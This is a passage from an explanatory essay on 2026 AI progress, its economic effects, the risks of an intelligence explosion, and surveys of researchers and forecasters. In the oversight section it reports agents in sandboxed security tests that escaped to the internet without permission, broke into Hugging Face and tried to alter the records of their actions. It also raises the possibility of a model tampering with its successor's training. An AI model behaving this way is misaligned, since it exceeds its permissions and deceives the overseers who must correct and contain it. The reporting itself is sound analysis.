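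The results were also cheap. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes the 372 results that OpenAI released on a single day in October, after giving its model about 4,000 major open problems. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. A typical result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which the paper very roughly estimates cost $100 to $1,000. Even if each failed attempt cost as much, the total would have been between $400,000 and $4 million, less than the cost of many single drug trials.

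Businesses have changed much less. About a quarter of American firms use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. In November 2025 the bureau broadened its question from the use of AI in producing goods and services to its use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026), so comparisons with earlier years exaggerate the growth. But counting firms understates how many people work where AI is in use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, puts the share last winter at 18% of firms, and at 32% when larger employers are given more weight.

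Organisations can also use AI without profiting from it. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,719 people for the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 80% thought AI had made them personally more productive. Only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's profits, about the same as a year earlier, although more organisations were using AI on a large scale. Nearly nine in ten of the respondents' organisations used AI regularly, so the share of all businesses profiting from it must be lower. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on productivity or employment over three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

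Profit is an imperfect measure of AI's effects. If every company in an industry cuts its costs with AI, competition can force them to pass the savings on to customers, leaving profits unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues also mention an experiment in which people said how much they would have to be paid to give up chatbots. The answers implied that users gain substantially more from chatbots than AI companies earn.

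The job market doesn't yet seem to be changing abruptly either. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects weak hiring and few layoffs to continue for another year. The bank counts 208,000 job cuts linked to AI, fewer than the 319,000 new construction jobs it counts at data centres. But Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) describes a few AI-heavy American industries in which output per worker is rising fast while payrolls shrink. Goldman's research suggests that wider job losses may not come until the next recession.

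Timing explains part of the contrast with mathematics. McKinsey's survey closed on 8 June, before most of the mathematical results appeared, so it describes companies using weaker models. A repeat of the survey in 2027 will be a fairer comparison.

### Checking, experiments, construction and consent

Timing can't explain the whole difference, because people using a better model still have to wait for the same things in the outside world. A proof needs no materials or permission, and a computer can often check it. Of OpenAI's 372 results, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three other proofs or parts of the collection's claims and repaired 14. Corrections of this sort can take years in medicine.

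A new drug must be tested in people, who take time to recover or fall ill. A new factory needs land, machinery and electricity. Much business also depends on the consent of customers, employees, regulators or neighbours. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth over three years, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Such opposition can slow AI progress itself, as well as its effects.

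If this explanation is right, the parts of business that most resemble mathematics should change first, and there are signs that they have. Software is one such part, because companies can test it in minutes and install it without any physical construction. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying some software because AI coding tools let them build it themselves. In technology companies the figure was 41%.

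Even in mathematics, bottlenecks limit how much AI speeds up the work. *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (dynomight, 2026) reports that AI often does in minutes what used to take hours, but has made dynomight, a blogger, only about 50% more productive. AI is still bad at some of the other steps, which include thinking of theorems and explaining them clearly. dynomight compares this to a trip from a flat in London to a friend's home in Rome. Planes ten times as fast wouldn't shorten the trip very much, because the traveller would still have to get to the airport and wait to board.

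dynomight doubts that the old way of working will last, however. Batteries at 1% of their present price would lead people to rebuild the energy system, and cheap proofs might change mathematics as deeply. But if doing mathematics includes understanding it, human brains set a limit on how fast people can do it. The mathematician Litt (2026), in *The End of Mathematics*, even sketches a future in which AI is superhuman at mathematics and progress stalls anyway. He offers it as a warning, and expects that mathematicians will find a way to adapt.

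Rapid change in one field need not spread to others. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859, changed daily life for almost nobody. Mathematics is good evidence that AI can transform a field within months when it can try and check ideas quickly. It is much weaker evidence about fields where either step is slow, unless AI finds ways to replace experiments with accurate simulations.

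### What very fast change could bring

If AI did get past these obstacles, the benefits could be great. Chan and colleagues write that an intelligence explosion could bring forward medical cures by years or decades, along with new technologies such as machines that build materials atom by atom. Slowing everything down would therefore also harm people, since someone with a fatal illness may not survive a ten-year delay in finding a cure.

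The same speed would make AI more dangerous. Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, worry first that threats would develop faster than defences. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus then copies itself and spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time. In January 2020, Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised it eleven months later, so an AI that produced the design in a second would have saved only two days.

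Computer security may be less one-sided, because attackers and defenders both work with software. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculates that small increases in the number or quality of defences can make up for huge growth in attacks. If an attacker has to pass several barriers that each stop nine attempts in ten, one more barrier cancels out a tenfold increase in attempts, and three more cancel out a thousandfold increase. This works only if breaking one barrier doesn't help with the next. Many organisations are also slow to install defences that already exist, so people can cause delays even when the technology is digital.

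Institutions would also have less time to respond. The European Union took more than three years to turn its AI Act from a proposal into law. If AI progress were ten times as fast, AI would advance as much in three years as it would in three decades at today's pace. Cunningham and colleagues also expect faster change to do more harm to workers. They compare it to the "China shock", when competition from Chinese imports destroyed American factory jobs faster than many towns could replace them.

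### Oversight and checks on power

Chan and colleagues also expect automation to weaken human oversight. People who no longer do AI research would have fewer chances to notice a problem and might lose the expertise to fix it. They could use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, but nobody yet knows how to make that reliable. A system with goals its developers didn't intend might tamper with the training of its successor, so that a fault in one generation would carry over to the next.

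Some loss of control has already happened on a small scale. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents a set of security tests that they were meant to complete in isolation. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to alter the records of what they had done. In *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, Olson (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models behaved in ways that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most did no known real-world harm. The incidents show that developers can't yet reliably contain agents, though not that AI systems would try to take over. Faster AI research would leave developers less time to solve this problem.

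The last danger on their list is that a group of people could use AI to gain unchecked power. Courts, rival companies and foreign governments can restrain a powerful group only as long as it can't vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre them. A government might use an intelligence explosion to turn a small military lead into a decisive one, and its rivals might attack first to prevent that. Inside a country, a leader who wants to seize power normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials. If AI did their jobs, the leader could seize power with the help of far fewer people.

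Competition might keep power spread out, because other developers soon match new models. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that freely available models are about four months behind the best private ones. But the same delay matters more when progress is faster. At ten times today's pace, four months would bring as much progress as 40 months do now, enough to get from a model that can barely help with a job to one that can do it alone.

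### Merging with machines, and reasons for slower change

Kurzweil hopes that people will keep up by merging with their machines. Chan and colleagues suggest something similar in a footnote, though they call it speculative: AI might speed up the development of links between brains and computers, which would help people think and coordinate much faster.

Brain implants are medical devices, and developing them takes surgery, years of trials and willing volunteers, so they are among the technologies that AI is likely to speed up least. If AI research accelerates through software alone, the AI that people need to keep up with would probably arrive well before the implants. The first people to get implants might also gain power over everyone else, which would make it harder to keep power in check. Merging with AI could still help in a slower transition, although people would need it less then.

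A slower transition is quite possible. AI could be superhuman at mathematics and computer security long before it is superhuman at everything, which would give society some warning. Even an AI that surpassed people at everything would have to wait for experiments, supplies of unusual materials and regulatory approval. Some of the extra research could go into safety, and AI might help governments make decisions faster.

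These delays offer uneven protection. The need for clinical trials slows down a vaccine but not a virus, and public opposition to a data centre won't stop a company from using the computers it already has. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare their own ways to slow AI progress, such as limits on how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period. They warn that a government could abuse these powers, for example by holding back every company except the one it favours.

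## What researchers and forecasters expect

Researchers at AI companies know things that outsiders can't observe, such as how an unfinished model performs or which promising ideas have failed. Surveys and interviews can reveal some of this. But most respondents also extrapolate from the same public trends, so even if a hundred of them agree, they may all be relying on one piece of evidence.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

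Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and asked whether they expected an intelligence explosion (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). They had invited 182 people. Of the 25 they interviewed, seven were from leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were from universities and five were from elsewhere.

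Field and colleagues don't report how many participants thought an intelligence explosion was likely. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 of the interviews include technical doubts about explosive growth. Twenty participants called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, though they could believe this and still think an explosion unlikely.

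The study's wording makes the answers harder to interpret. One of its definitions of an intelligence explosion refers to exponential growth in AI capabilities, and another to explosive growth "beyond our comprehension". Someone could easily expect the first and doubt the second.

Participants mentioned compute as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought AI could produce plenty of ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad. METR's 2026 tests fit this view, since models did best on tasks with checkable answers and worse on those that needed judgement.

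Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvements. University researchers were more divided, and several expected obstacles that would require new concepts. Participants had explanations for the split:

- Company researchers said they had watched one confident objection after another turn out to be wrong. They also said that their managers encouraged them to discuss self-improvement, and that strong believers often leave universities to join AI companies.
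- A doctoral student said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor said that academic culture rewards criticism.
- More sceptical participants pointed out that AI companies have to impress investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate.

These are reasons to suspect bias on both sides, but they don't show who is right. The interviews are much better evidence of why AI researchers disagree than of how many hold each view, because the sample is small and selective. Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement, and others through personal contacts and recommendations.

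One forecast from the interviews has held up well. A company researcher suggested that time horizons might reach 40 hours in spring 2027, after five more doublings of about four months each. METR put them at up to 27 hours in November 2026, doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would reach 40 hours in January 2027.

### How the wording changes the date

In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed more than 2,700 people who had published at leading AI conferences, and asked some of them to judge an argument for an intelligence explosion. The argument was that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Just over half of those who answered gave this at least about an even chance of being broadly correct.

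The question is useful because it separates the feedback from the automation that would start it. A researcher could accept the argument and still expect that automation to be a century away. But the answers are three years old, from a time when AI agents could do very little research.

The same survey shows how much wording can matter. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) points out that the median date for human-level AI was 2047 when it was defined as machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 when it was defined as machines that could do every occupation that well. Since occupations consist of tasks, the dates should be close together. Answers also differed greatly depending on whether AI Impacts asked for the probability of a milestone being reached by a given year or for the year by which that probability would reach a given level.

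The Forecasting Research Institute runs a newer survey, a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, together with "superforecasters", who have unusually accurate records on other questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panel members answered its latest questions about long-term progress between 20 April and 11 May 2026. They had to forecast an AI system that

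- is commercially available,
- outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each, and
- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

| Asked in | Respondents | What AI must be able to do | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI researchers | every task | 2047 |
| 2023 | AI researchers | every occupation | 2116 |
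| April–May 2026 | experts on the panel | every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
| April–May 2026 | superforecasters | every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |

The two dates from 2026 assume that such AI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, such AI has only about a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 and doesn't reach a 50% chance until the late 2050s.

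These dates are not forecasts of an intelligence explosion. A single profession that AI can't master would delay the milestone, but it wouldn't stop AI from automating AI research. Panel members also had to predict when most of the panel would agree that such AI exists, so their answers depend partly on how quickly they expect their colleagues to be convinced. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier report because of an error about this kind of question. If everyone expects a fifth of the panel to say progress was rapid, for example, that doesn't mean there is a one-in-five chance of rapid progress.

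Another of the panel's questions, closer to Kurzweil's idea of a rupture, used a scale of technological importance devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to that of electricity, 24% to that of agriculture, and 11% to that of the rise of humans. So they saw about a one-in-three chance of change at least as deep as the arrival of farming, ten years before their median date for AI that beats professionals at everything. Superforecasters gave nearly the same answers, and both groups expected more from AI than they had nine months earlier.

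The panel has already been too cautious about the near future. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete 3.4-hour tasks 80% of the time. METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey had closed. The median expert expected AI to reach eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2028. If this measure has doubled every 3.6 months since May, the rate METR reports for time horizons at 50% reliability, AI passed eight hours in October 2026.

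This is a reason to expect the panel's other dates to move earlier, but it doesn't show by how much. Few people have a record on forecasts that take decades to check, and those who do have made errors in both directions. Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of 2050, and a later model by Davidson gave 2040. With newer data, Davidson's model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

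### Faster research and its effects

Forecasters disagree about whether AI progress will accelerate, and even more about how an acceleration would affect the world. In a pilot study published in August 2025, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely it was that, before 2029, AI would make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The study measured progress by effective compute.

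The median expert put the chance of this threefold acceleration at 20%, and the median superforecaster at 8%. The deadline probably lowered both figures. The two fast years would have to begin by January 2027, so even someone who expected the acceleration to begin in 2028 would have given it a low probability.

The participants then supposed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median forecast rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly changed, at 20.5%. Such evidence would therefore remove most of the disagreement about acceleration. Better scores on RE-Bench would not have this effect, because many participants already expected AI to surpass people by 2027 on its tasks, which take about a day.

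The two groups disagreed sharply about the effects of acceleration. METR asked about four extreme outcomes, including a disaster on the scale of Covid and a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for every outcome, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained.

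In their written reasons, the experts generally said that AI progress could accelerate this much only if AI matched people across the board, and that such AI would transform energy use. The superforecasters disagreed about what the acceleration would imply, and they expected technical barriers, physical limits and human decisions to prevent extreme effects. The same obstacles make change in medicine and business slower than progress in mathematics.

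The pilot had only 18 participants, so the exact medians mean little, and some individual estimates differed by several orders of magnitude. But it shows that better measurements of AI research may not bring forecasters much closer to agreement about what happens outside the laboratory.

### Anthropic's staff and the American public

In August 2026, Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared what the company's staff and the general public expected AI to be able to do by 2030. Among staff, 91% expected it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then.

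The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. They also saw a similar link between automation and unemployment, since in both groups the people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected more unemployment. So they seem to disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, whereas the experts and superforecasters in METR's pilot disagreed mainly about its effects.

*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that Anthropic received answers from 1,334 staff and that the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel. Between 12% and 21% of the adults answered "don't know", depending on the question, and Anthropic excluded those answers from the percentages. Staff couldn't choose "don't know", but they could skip a question.

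Anthropic also used its own economic model to calculate the growth each person's answers implied for the American economy in 2030. The median was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff. At 17.1% a year, the economy would double in about four and a half years, which would be unprecedented for the United States in peacetime. That rate is still well below the 30% that economists call explosive growth. The respondents didn't forecast growth, so these figures depend on the model as much as on their answers.

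Anthropic's staff have an advantage in forecasting AI because they can use the company's unreleased models. But they also benefit financially if investors expect a great deal from AI, and many joined the company because they already had high expectations themselves. Their estimates of their own productivity have probably been too high. In this survey, 59% of staff said that AI cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of Americans who use AI at work. Better tools, more practice and enthusiasm may each explain some of that gap.

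All these surveys and interviews took place before OpenAI released its mathematical results in October 2026 and before METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled. When Morning Consult repeated its questions with 7,613 adults in late September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had already risen from 39% to 44%.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes, mostly month by month, how a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research. Unlike a median date, the scenario includes the steps along the way, so readers can check the early ones before the later ones are due.

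The scenario depends on how much AI speeds up the search for better algorithms:

| Date in the scenario | What AI can do | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | help researchers with coding | 1.5 times |
| March 2027 | outperform the best human programmers | 4 to 5 times |
| August 2027 | outperform the best human AI researchers | 25 times |
| December 2027 | far outperform people at almost everything | about 2,000 times |

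Not all of its authors thought this timing was the most likely. Eli Lifland's median date for the superhuman programmer, for example, was 2030. In December 2025, the group released a new model that put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its old one had. Most of the change came from better modelling of how much AI would speed up research before full automation, and less from new evidence. If one modelling choice can move the date by several years, the original timetable was misleadingly precise.

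In some of the new model's simulations, AI goes from automating research to superintelligence within months, while in others progress stalls until the company gets more compute. The outcome depends mainly on whether AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Drawing on both the model and his own judgement, Lifland estimated a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow automated coding within a year, and a 60% chance that it would do so within three years.

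By mid-2026, the group estimated that AI was progressing at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. AI took over much of the coding in early 2026, as the scenario predicted. Contrary to the scenario, China had not merged its leading AI projects by the middle of the year, and AI was less prominent in public opinion than predicted.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, also tried a simpler forecast based on the uplift that AI gives programmers. He assumed an uplift of 2 in mid-2026 and thought coding would be fully automated when it reached about 20. If the gain above 1 doubles every five months, it takes 21 months to grow from 1 to 19, which puts full automation in spring 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, closer to what Anthropic's staff surveys suggest, it would come in autumn 2027. But this method relies partly on people's estimates of their own productivity, so it can't independently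 check what insiders believe.

The scenario's early speed-ups look reasonable so far, since METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had about doubled by October 2026, mostly because of AI. But in the scenario, the speed-up grows from about 4 times to 25 times in five months, and then to 2,000 times in four more. A doubling that is nearly on schedule is weak evidence for that later growth, which depends on AI choosing and judging experiments better than any person can.
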